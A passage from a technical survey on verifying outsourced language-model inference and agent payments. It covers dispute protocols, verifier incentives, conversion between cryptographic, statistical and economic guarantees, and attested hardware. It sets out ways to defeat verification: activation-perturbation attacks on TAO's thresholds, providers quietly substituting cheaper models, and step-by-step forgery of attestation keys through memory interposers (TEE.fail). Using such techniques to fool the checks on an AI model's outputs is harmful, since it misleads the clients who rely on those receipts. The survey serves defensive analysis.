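Anchuri and colleagues prove that the referee always accepts the correct claim if one of the two parties is honest. This guarantee covers the forgery that alters a single neuron, which their random-path test would almost always miss. They give no running times for the protocol.

### Making two honest runs agree

Bisection fails if two honest parties get different results, as they often do when they run floating-point arithmetic on different machines. Conway and colleagues avoid this with fixed-point numbers and with floating-point software that rounds identically on every machine. Their referee is a contract that simulates one instruction of a simple processor.

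Running a whole model on that simulated processor would be slow, and the processor can address only 4 gigabytes of memory, while the 7-billion-parameter model that Conway and colleagues use as an example needs about 26. They therefore split the dispute into two phases. The parties first bisect over the operations in the model's graph, such as one matrix multiplication, which they can compute on ordinary hardware. Only the disputed operation then runs on the simulated processor, which loads data as needed, and the parties bisect over its instructions. Conway and colleagues expect the two-phase design to make disputes tens or even hundreds of times faster, though Anchuri and colleagues note that the paper has no empirical results.

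*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) measured the overhead of exact agreement. The system, from the company Gensyn, handles training as well as inference. Two or more providers do the same job, and if their results differ, the referee finds the first training step where they disagree, then the first such operation within it. Checking that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

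Verde's library of reproducible operators, RepOps, fixes the order of additions in every sum. Different entries of a matrix product can still be computed in parallel, but the additions within each entry happen one after another. The table shows how much longer RepOps takes than standard PyTorch.

| Model and GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, T4 (16 GB) | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-1B, A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
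| Llama-8B, A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

For Llama-8B, two providers each take 1.98 times as long as an ordinary run, so together they use about four times the computing. The comparison is at 32-bit precision, and most services run at 16 bits or fewer, so the real difference would be larger. RepOps also worked only on a single GPU, so it can't run models too large for one.

Resolving disputes over training takes little extra computation. If the providers save 20 checkpoints and divide each disputed stretch into 20 again, they repeat less than 6% of the training. The guarantee fails if every provider is dishonest, because the referee can expose all but one of them and will then accept the last one's wrong answer.

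### Settling a dispute within a tolerance

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) lets providers keep their usual GPU software and accepts small differences in results. Yao, Su and colleagues ran each model on four types of GPU, recorded how much each operation's results varied between machines, and set the thresholds for acceptable differences at three times the largest variations. In a dispute, the challenger looks for the first part of the computation whose outputs differ from its own by more than the threshold. The parties then divide that part and repeat the search until one operation remains.

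There are two ways to judge that operation. A program can compare the error with a theoretical limit on rounding. This needs no trusted judges, but for language models the limit is 100 to 1,000 times looser than the measured variation. Otherwise, a committee reruns the operation and votes using the measured thresholds.

On Qwen3-8B, the settings needed for normal service added 0.3% to the running time. A dispute that halved the disputed part at each step took 13 steps. It required the challenger to do work equal to 0.46 to 1.00 runs of the model, on top of the run that revealed the problem. Posting a result on Ethereum used about 226,000 gas, and a full dispute used about 2 million.

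Yao and colleagues also attacked the scheme by searching for small changes to the activations that would make the model choose a different word. Up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded against the theoretical limits the team uses in practice. None of the attacks on 250 inputs succeeded against the measured thresholds, which suggests that at most about 1.2% of such attacks would. But using the measured thresholds requires an honest majority on the committee, so one honest challenger is no longer enough.

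The targets were also difficult. Even in the easiest group, the target word started about 18 points behind the model's first choice, and the failed attacks closed the gap by 0.8 to 2.1 points on average. An attack might therefore succeed when the target word trails by only half a point. Yao and colleagues suggest a fixed tie-breaking rule for such close choices.

### The verifier's dilemma

In an optimistic scheme, the work is run a second time only if somebody chooses to check it. A challenger usually has to do that second run to find an error, so the scheme is cheaper than hiring two providers only when nobody checks.

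Conway and colleagues model the choice as a game. Checking costs C, a successful challenge earns R, and the checker loses L if a false result gets through. If the provider cheats with probability x, checking earns xR − C on average and not checking earns −xL. Checking therefore pays only if

x > C/(R + L).

The provider gains B from a successful cheat, loses its stake S if caught, and spends C on honest work. If the verifier checks with probability v, cheating pays when

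v < (B + C)/(B + S).

No outcome is stable if both sides act the same way every time. Checking wastes money if the provider never cheats, but cheating is profitable if nobody checks, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma. In the only equilibrium, both sides act at random, at exactly these two thresholds.

For example, if C = $0.50, B = L = $1 and R = S = $49, the provider cheats on 1% of jobs and the verifier checks 3%. Of 10,000 results, 100 are false, and the verifier catches three of them. Raising the stake and the reward to $490 cuts the false results to about ten, but the verifier then checks only 0.3% of jobs and will probably catch none.

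*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about rollups, which process blockchain transactions elsewhere and post results that are accepted unless someone challenges them. In its model, verifiers can also challenge a result without checking it, and they are penalized if the challenge is wrong.

### Giving verifiers something to find

Teutsch and Reitwießner reject a flat fee for checking because verifiers could collect it without doing the work. Paying verifiers only when they find errors does not help if they expect to find none. Truebit therefore introduces errors deliberately. The provider prepares a right and a wrong answer, and random bits that verifiers cannot predict determine which one it must post. In about one task in a thousand, it must post the wrong answer, and whoever reports the error wins a jackpot.

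The jackpot has to pay for all the checks that found nothing. If a check costs $0.50, a lone verifier needs a jackpot of at least $500. Truebit pays out at most a third of its fund at once, so the fund must hold at least $1,500. The jackpot shrinks if several verifiers report the same error, and irregular income may discourage people from verifying. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that the client would pay a verification tax of 500% to 5,000% of the task's cost, or $2.50 to $25 on a $0.50 task.

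Large jackpots could also tempt a provider to post a wrong answer and challenge it under another name, so deposits must exceed the expected jackpot. For language models, the planted answers would have to resemble real cheating. Verifiers could find obvious nonsense by skimming the text, but would still miss a reply from a quantized model.

Conway and colleagues instead adopt an "attention challenge", which penalizes verifiers that don't check the answer. The provider first publishes only a hash of its answer. Each verifier hashes the answer together with its own address, and must respond if the result falls below a threshold. A verifier that hasn't computed the answer can't tell whether it must respond. If a response is due with probability p, failing to respond costs G, and computing the answer costs C, then checking is worthwhile whenever pG > C. For a job that costs $0.001, they suggest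 a $1 deposit and p = 0.1%, which adds about $0.002 per request. Those values make pG equal to C, so a real system would need a slightly larger deposit or probability.

A correct response shows that the verifier knew the answer, but the verifier may have got it from someone else. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) addresses this by replacing the jackpots with a requirement that each participant mix a private secret into a commitment to its trace and open a random part of that commitment.

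Yao and colleagues add random audits, which users pay for through their fees. They suggest a target detection rate of 5%, counting both audits and voluntary challenges. Voluntary checking can stop when cheating is rare, so it would be safer for audits alone to reach the target.

### Who gets the reward

A cheating provider that expects to be caught can file the winning challenge itself under another name. If the reward is the whole bond, the provider gets all its money back. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, examine when a scheme can prevent this and still pay honest challengers.

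Lee and colleagues model N challengers who find the same false result, with fewer than half of them colluding with the provider. Finding the error costs each challenger up to a, and carrying the challenge through costs up to b. The provider loses a bond D. A share α of the bond goes to the winners, and the contract destroys the rest. Lee and colleagues want every honest challenger to at least break even on average, and the provider and its allies to lose at least a fraction η of the bond.

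| Who gets paid | Who decides the order | Can honest challengers break even? |
|---|---|---|
| One winner | the provider, by selling places | no |
| One winner | a block builder, by selling places | no, if bidding is competitive |
| One winner | chance | yes, if αD ≥ Na + b |
| Every valid challenger | does not matter | yes, if αD ≥ N(a + b) |

In the first case, the provider's ally can outbid everyone, because the payment goes back to the provider. In the second, competing bids use up the reward, and the winner cannot recover the cost of finding the error. When the winner is chosen at random, each of N challengers wins only one time in N, so the reward has to grow with N.

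Paying every challenger removes the competition to be first, but it costs more. With 100 challengers, a = $0.50 and b = $10, the reward must be at least $60 if one winner is picked at random and at least $1,050 if all the challengers share it.

The share α also has an upper limit. If allies make up a fraction φ of the challengers, they recover φαD, so the loss is large enough only if φα ≤ 1 − η. With 40 allies among 100 challengers and η = 70%, α can be at most 75%, and the bond must be at least $1,400. Lee and colleagues point out that this minimum bond depends on the number of allies and not on the number of honest challengers. In the example, that holds only up to 133 challengers, because beyond that even the whole $1,400 would not cover everyone's costs.

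These results assume a single-stage dispute in which every challenge to a false result succeeds. The impossibility results also assume that every honest challenger must break even. Lee and colleagues accept that a scheme could aim for only one honest challenger to break even, but safety would then depend on who takes part. A client that can hire a known auditor might still prefer such a scheme.

The break-even calculation assumes the provider has already cheated. It leaves out the cost of checking honest results, so even the design that pays everyone does not solve the verifier's dilemma. If one result in 1,000 is false, the reward must cover about 1,000 checks. Otherwise, the scheme also needs planted errors, attention challenges or paid audits.

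### Evidence that a challenger exists

A long record without disputes may mean that the provider is honest, that nobody is checking, or that challenges are not getting through. In the $49 example, there is a 74% chance that 1,000 results pass without a dispute, although about ten of them are false. Sun and colleagues therefore say that schemes relying on a challenger give only restricted support for receipt soundness.

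A past dispute that a challenger won is better evidence, but it shows only that someone was checking at that time. The most direct test, as with bribed evaluators, is to plant false results and count how many are successfully challenged before the deadline. Truebit's forced errors would also provide this measurement, but slowly. Supporting a detection rate of 95% requires about 60 planted errors, all caught, which would take about 60,000 tasks at one error per thousand.

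The tests should include subtle substitutions, busy periods on the network and disputes that run to the last round. The client also needs to know that the challengers can obtain the inputs and weights, have enough money for several disputes at once, and do not belong to the provider. Recent proofs of independent execution would show that the challengers are still running the computations themselves.

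A detection rate measured on $1 jobs may not hold for a job on which a false output is worth $1 million to the provider. The provider could then bribe every known challenger with more than the reward for a challenge, so the client would need evidence of a challenger whom the provider cannot identify or bribe.

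## Converting and combining the three kinds of guarantee

A client often relies on several guarantees for one job, such as a proof with an error probability, an evaluator with a measured error rate and a provider's $1,000 bond, and it wants to know how safe it is to pay. With a little extra information, the client can convert some of these guarantees into one another, but not all of them.

| | Cryptographic | Statistical | Economic |
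|---|---|---|---|
| What is bounded | the chance that an attempt to pass off a false output succeeds | the rate of false acceptance | the attacker's expected cost per success |
| Against whom | every PPT adversary | cheats drawn from a stated distribution, on stated tasks | attackers in the strategy class who want money |
| Main assumptions | the hash function and proof system hold, and the proved relation matches ψ | future tasks and cheats resemble the tested ones | penalties are collectible, and nobody gains more than the floor |
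| Evidence | a theorem, an error calculation, reviewed code and the proof itself | trials with honest and cheating providers | locked funds, audit records and an estimate of possible gains |
| How it fails | after a break, any false output can pass | a new cheat passes far more often than the tested ones | one job becomes worth more than the floor, or nobody enforces the penalty |

### From a probability to a cost

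Suppose each attempt costs the attacker at least c and succeeds with probability at most ε, whatever happened in earlier attempts. An attacker who makes an average of m attempts spends at least cm on average and has at most an εm chance of succeeding at least once. The expected cost per success is therefore at least c/ε.

The price of an attempt matters as much as the error probability. If retries are private, the provider pays only for computing. At a billion attempts per second, an error probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ yields a false acceptance after about 18 minutes on average, or 61 cents of computing on a machine that rents for $2 an hour. At the same speed, a false acceptance at Sable's 2⁻¹⁰³ would take about 320 trillion years on average. But if every attempt goes to a live verifier and every failure costs the provider $50, a false acceptance costs at least about $55 trillion on average, even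 at 2⁻⁴⁰.

This floor applies only while the error bound holds. Veil's setup was faulty, so the attacker who emptied the service could use a short calculation instead of guessing to produce a false proof that passed verification every time.

A cryptographic bound implies a statistical one. It holds for every task and every efficient cheating strategy, so under the same assumptions it holds on average over any distribution of tasks and strategies.

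### From an error rate and a penalty to a cost

A test with a measured error rate becomes an economic guarantee once failing it has a price. If the test misses a fraction β of cheats and a provider that fails it loses D, each attempt costs (1 − β)D on average and succeeds with probability β. The floor is

(1 − β)D/β.

With D = $50 and β = 5%, the floor is $950. The earlier scheme that catches 1% of cheats has β = 99%, so the same penalty gives a floor of about 50 cents.

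The new floor applies only to the cheats for which β was measured. If somebody finds a cheat that passes 60% of the time, the floor drops from $950 to $33, even though the test and the penalty are the same.

Rational proofs, in which the payment rule rewards a true answer, can sometimes be converted in the other direction, from an economic guarantee to a statistical one. Chen and colleagues require that the best expected payment for every true statement exceed the best one for every false statement by a fixed margin. Suppose the protocol pays between $0 and $1. The client replaces each payment with a lottery that has the same average, so that 76 cents becomes a 76% chance of a dollar. The client accepts if it pays the dollar, so the probability of acceptance equals the expected payment. It can then run the protocol many times and count the acceptances to tell true statements from false ones.

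The condition is stricter than what a rational proof requires. A rational proof only has to make the truth pay better than a lie about the same question, while the conversion compares payments across different questions. In the earlier example, the provider reports what fraction of a million records meet a condition and earns 1 − (X − q)² dollars. Suppose the client wants to know whether the fraction exceeds one half. An honest provider earns 76 cents on average whether the true fraction is 0.6 or 0.4. The client would accept equally often in both cases, so it could not tell yes from no by counting acceptances.

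Even when the condition holds, the conversion takes many runs if the margin is small. With a margin of one cent, about 92,000 runs are enough to bring both error probabilities below 1%, by Hoeffding's inequality.

An accept-or-reject proof is easier to convert into payments. In a protocol that Chen and colleagues describe, the provider earns 50 cents for answering "no". If it answers "yes", it must attach a proof, and it earns $1 if the proof passes and nothing if it fails. If a false proof passes at most a third of the time, a false "yes" earns at most about 33 cents on average, which is about 17 cents less than the provider would earn for an honest "no".

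### Where conversion stops

A cost floor gives no probability until somebody models what attackers stand to gain. Let g be the most that anyone could gain from a false output on a randomly chosen job. If all attackers want profit, they attack only jobs where g is at least the floor c, and Markov's inequality gives

Pr[g ≥ c] ≤ E[g]/c.

With an average g of $15 and a floor of $1,500, at most 1% of jobs are worth attacking. That bound depends on the $15 estimate. A single job worth $1 million in a batch of 10,000 raises the average by $100 and the bound to almost 8%. The bound also doesn't cover honest mistakes or attackers with other motives.

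An acceptance rate averaged over sampled cheats doesn't give a bound over all adversaries, because an adversary picks the cheat that works best. For a fixed list of cheats, the client can test each one separately and take the worst result. If none of 300 attempts at one cheat is accepted, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that its acceptance rate is at most 1%. For 20 cheats, each bound needs 99.75% confidence if all of them are to hold together with 95% confidence. That takes about 600 attempts per cheat, or 12,000 in all, again with no acceptances. These bounds don't cover cheats missing from the list.

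### How attested hardware produces a receipt

Hardware attestation, the signed statement from a trusted execution environment about the code it runs, fits none of the three columns neatly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works for a language model:

1. The server starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts its memory with keys that the server's own operating system never has.
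2. The processor computes a hash of the software loaded at launch, called the measurement.
3. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and encrypts its traffic with the processor and with other GPUs.
4. The processor and the GPU each sign a report, using keys that trace back to their manufacturers. The client compares the measurement with the hash of the software it expects.
5. The GPU releases its session keys only after these checks succeed.

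*C8s* (2026), a design for running many such machines together, combines the processor's and GPU's evidence into one report, so a client cannot check one and forget the other.

These steps establish which software started, but a receipt must be about a particular output. The measured program must therefore check the model's weights against the agreed commitment, and use a key named in the report to sign each reply together with its prompt.

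Confidential computing lets the provider use ordinary floating-point software and keep both the weights and the prompts secret, but the client has to trust hardware and software that outsiders can barely inspect. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that the GPU's kernel module is the only open-source component of NVIDIA's system, so the paper can offer only reasoned guesses about some of the other components.

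### What it costs to forge an attestation

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on DDR5, the current generation of server memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, but the researchers built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron.

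The attack works because the memory encryption is deterministic. The same data written to the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

1. To sign a report, Intel's software multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a secret number. It handles a few bits of the number at a time, using each group of bits to look up an entry in a table.
2. The attackers modify the operating system so that this table sits on the memory module they are watching.
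3. They record the ciphertext of each entry as the software fills the table.
4. When the software later reads an entry, they recognize its ciphertext and learn the corresponding bits.
5. With the whole secret number from one signature, they can calculate the signing key.

Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a machine that Intel's system listed as fully up to date. They could use it to sign any report on any computer. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different machine as their own, and ran a language model application with no protection while its attestation checks succeeded.

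The Hacker News (2025) reports the equipment costs of two other attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, which work on the older DDR4 memory. For *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues built an interposer that makes the memory discard chosen writes, so the processor keeps reading old data that still decrypts correctly. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* puts its cost at under $200. Two more attacks need no equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one that worked every time, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents one that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of an older AMD processor.

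| Attack | Year | Equipment | Access needed | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | under $50 | physical | access to protected memory on Intel SGX |
| WireTap | 2025 | about $1,000 | physical | Intel SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | under $1,000 | physical, and control of the operating system | Intel attestation keys |
| Fabricked | 2026 | none | control of the server's firmware | forged AMD reports |
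| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* | 2026 | none | software | root secret of AMD's Milan chips |
| DDRop | 2026 | under $200 | physical, and control of the server's software | forged Intel TDX reports |

The manufacturers' replies depend on whether the attack is physical. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the company's promised protection doesn't cover physical interposers. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation, for the same reason. But AMD issued firmware updates against Fabricked, because its threat model treats the firmware as untrusted. In its notice on the two DDR4 attacks, Intel says some newer processors have an integrity mode that helps against attacks like Battering RAM, and advises anyone relying on a platform to find out how the platform's owner protects it physically.

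Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Some services now accept attestations only from machines in known data centres, or from a list of approved processors. Such a check helps only if the client's connection ends at the machine that passed it. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that none stopped an attacker from diverting the client to a compromised machine.

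### Two readings of an attested receipt

Attestation can be seen as cryptographic soundness that holds only if the chip is secure. If nobody extracts the signing key or interferes with the measured program, forging a receipt requires forging a digital signature, which has a negligible chance of success. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of large models, assumes that NVIDIA's H100 GPU is trustworthy and excludes memory interposers and swapped GPUs from its threat model.

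Proof systems have conditions too, as defenders of this reading can point out. Groth16 is sound only if somebody destroyed the secrets from its setup. A client can arrange for the provider never to have those secrets, but an attesting chip, with the key inside it, may be in the provider's own building, where installing the TEE.fail device would take about three minutes. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) makes a similar objection to the manufacturers' replies, since many customers bought the technology specifically to resist attackers with physical access.

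Attestation can instead be treated as a floor on the cost of an attack. The attacker must buy equipment, get access to a suitable server and do some skilled work. But this is a one-time expense, so if extracting a key costs F and the attacker then signs n false receipts, each one costs F/n. At F = $1,000, a provider that saves half a cent per reply by running a cheaper model breaks even after 200,000 replies. A client could restore a floor by limiting the total value that depends on any one key, but it would need to know about every other client relying on that key.

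The $1,000 figure is also only an upper bound on the cost of the cheapest attack, because it is what one group paid. A floor has to be the minimum cost over every attack in the strategy class. Before TEE.fail, a client might have set the floor at $170,000. On an AMD server without the Fabricked update, the equipment cost was zero.

As a compromise, Virani (2026), in *AZR*, suggests treating attestation as a probabilistic guarantee. A client may well believe there is a 1% chance that a certain chip is compromised. But this differs from a 1% error rate per receipt, because if the chip is compromised, the provider can forge every receipt that chip signs, so repeating the check on the same chip does not reduce the risk.

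The choice between the readings should depend on who controls the machine. A provider that rents a server from a large cloud company normally cannot open the case, so the conditional reading is reasonable if the client trusts the cloud company and the software is up to date. A provider that owns the server can break the condition for about $1,000, so the client should ask what the provider could gain from one stolen key.

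### Adding up error probabilities

A workflow can go wrong in several places, and the client wants one figure for the whole. Let F₁, F₂, … be the events that could lead to a false acceptance, with probabilities of at most ε₁, ε₂, …. The union bound states that

Pr[at least one of them happens] ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + ….

The sum of the events' probabilities is at least the probability that one or more of them happens, even if the events are dependent. For two events with a probability of 1% each, the probability that at least one happens is 1% if they always happen together, 1.99% if they are independent, and 2% if they never happen together.

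Suppose a client pays for a report based on 1,000 model replies and will tolerate a 1% chance of paying for bad work.

| What could go wrong | Bound |
|---|---|
| at least one of 1,000 false proofs passes, at 2⁻⁴⁰ each | 0.0000001% |
| a random audit misses falsified source data | 0.3% |
| the evaluator approves a bad report | 0.5% |
| Total | 0.8% |

The job's total error of 0.8% is within the budget. Replacing the proofs with ones that have an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ would leave the total at 0.8%, while halving the evaluator's error would reduce it to 0.55%. The evaluator's error is also the hardest to get evidence for. To support a false approval rate of 0.5%, the evaluator would have to reject about 600 known bad reports without a mistake.

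The 0.8% applies to one report. Over 100 reports, the error bounds add up to 80%, so a client that wants at most a 1% chance of any mistake must reduce the error to 0.01% per report. Sun and colleagues also require each bound to hold given everything that happened earlier in the workflow. The verifier's fresh random draws satisfy this, but a measured rate may not, because a provider that sees which reports pass can adjust the next one.

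If the evaluator ran on attested hardware, the chip would go in the list of assumptions rather than in the table, because nobody has a defensible number for it.

Adding the failure probabilities is right when any one failure is enough to let bad work through. When the provider must get past two checks on the same output, the client can multiply their miss rates only if the checks' mistakes are independent. Checks that miss 5% and 10% of bad outputs would then together miss 0.5%. Without evidence of independence, the client can claim only that the two checks together miss at most 5%, since the outputs that fool the first check may all fool the second.

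### Costs, deadlines and assumptions

An error of 0.8% and a minimum attack cost of $1,500 can't be meaningfully added together. Sun and colleagues keep each bound in its own units and compare it with its own threshold. For example, a client might ask for an error of at most 1%, an attack cost of at least $1,000 and payment by Friday.

Floors do not simply add up either. When either of two attacks is enough, the cheaper one sets the floor, as with bribing and misleading evaluators. If the attacker has to both bribe evaluators for $1,500 and forge an attestation for $1,000, the client can count on a floor of $2,500 only if no expense serves both purposes. A single payment to an insider, for example, might cover both.

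Delays along a path add up. In Sun and colleagues' reference task, a receipt must reach the payment contract by time 12, and payment must follow by time 16. Delivery may take up to 10 steps, so the verifier has to accept by time 2. This leaves no time for a second attempt if an evaluator fails to answer. Allowing a second attempt would mean moving the later deadlines.

The assumptions behind the guarantees must also hold at the same time. Confidential hardware hides the prompt from everyone outside, but an optimistic scheme needs challengers who can rerun the job. A client can rely on both only if the challengers see the prompt too. They could do so inside attested machines of their own, but then both guarantees would depend on the same chips.

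Sun and colleagues also rule out circular justifications. Suppose a scheme assumes its evaluators are honest because dishonest ones lose their bonds, but the same evaluators vote on who loses a bond. The penalties meant to keep evaluators honest then depend on most evaluators already being honest, and a corrupt majority can avoid them. The client needs outside evidence of misconduct to break the circle.

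Different requests can also use different mechanisms. Virani scores each request's risk by its economic value, its exposure to attack and the sensitivity of its data, then uses the score to choose between attested hardware, an optimistic scheme and a zero-knowledge proof. For BERT-Base, a small language model, Virani estimates that this lowers blockchain fees by 61% compared with using zero-knowledge proofs for every request, though several of the thesis's figures are projections rather than measurements.

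An average over such a mixture can mislead. Suppose 40% of requests go to a mechanism that misses 1% of cheats, 40% to one that misses 0.1%, and 20% to proofs that miss practically none. The average miss rate is 0.44%, but a provider that can make valuable requests look harmless faces the 1% rate on all of them. Virani's threat model includes this kind of manipulation, so the client's risk classifier must also resist attack.

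### Losing a guarantee between steps

Sun and colleagues call a workflow closed if every guarantee the task requires exists and every later decision that depends on a guarantee uses it. They distinguish two kinds of failure. A hole is a required guarantee that nothing in the workflow provides, such as acceptance for a provider whose only evaluator has stopped responding. A break is a guarantee that exists but has no effect, such as a valid rejection that the payment contract never reads.

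They tested eight simulated workflows, which differed in whether payment required a receipt, whether a program could check the work, and whether verification and payment took place on the same blockchain. The tasks in these workflows imposed 68 requirements in total.

| | Before repairs | After all repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | 9 | 16 |
| Unestablished | 38 | 40 |
| Holes | 18 | 12 |
| Breaks | 3 | 0 |

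A requirement is "unestablished" if nobody has shown that it holds or that it fails. The repairs removed every break, mostly by making the payment step check the complete receipt. Several holes remained because some payments still missed their deadlines and only the appointed evaluator could accept subjective work. The 40 unestablished requirements include whether taking part is worthwhile for providers and whether the evaluators are accurate, which no change to a payment contract can settle.

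### How existing systems rate

Sun and colleagues take the same strict approach when they rate 12 systems and standards for agent commerce. A system fully supports receipt soundness if its documented design bounds the acceptance of bad work using only standard cryptography and a working blockchain. Support is restricted if the design covers only part of the claim or needs further conditions, such as trustworthy hardware or an honest evaluator. Support is absent if the claim applies to the system but nothing establishes it.

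The table lists the seven systems with restricted support for soundness and the five with none. It also gives the ratings for completeness and evidence. Evidence here means a record from which someone could reconstruct the decision.

| System | Soundness | Completeness | Evidence | What soundness depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | restricted | not applicable | restricted | the validator and any linked evidence |
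| ACP | restricted | none | restricted | the evaluator |
| ERC-8183 | restricted | none | restricted | the evaluator |
| A402 | restricted | restricted | restricted | trusted hardware |
| OKX APP | restricted | restricted | restricted | a broker and dispute rules |
| Bittensor | restricted | restricted | none | honest validators |
| Olas | restricted | restricted | restricted | the participants in the service |
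| AP2, x402 | none | not applicable | restricted | |
| MPP | none | not applicable | none | |
| Fetch.ai, SingularityNET | none | none | none | |

The ratings measure what each system's design supports, not how often the system pays for bad work in practice. The three payment protocols, AP2, x402 and MPP, may still authorize payments well, which is their purpose. Sun and colleagues also chose the 12 systems deliberately and left out closed platforms, so zero out of 12 is not an estimate for the whole market.

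Protocols rated "restricted" vary widely. A402 ties payment to an attested computation, and a client that trusts the hardware may need nothing more. ERC-8183 has the same rating but accepts any work the evaluator approves. A client therefore has to read the condition as well as the rating.

Sun and colleagues rated five families of mechanisms in the same way: zero-knowledge receipts, attested hardware, optimistic receipts, staked arbitration and settlement between blockchains. Zero-knowledge receipts fully support soundness for the relation proved. Of the other four families, three have restricted support for soundness and one has none. No family fully supports completeness. For example, a proof can miss the deadline or exceed the budget, and a provider that uses attested hardware may be unable to issue receipts while waiting for a security update.
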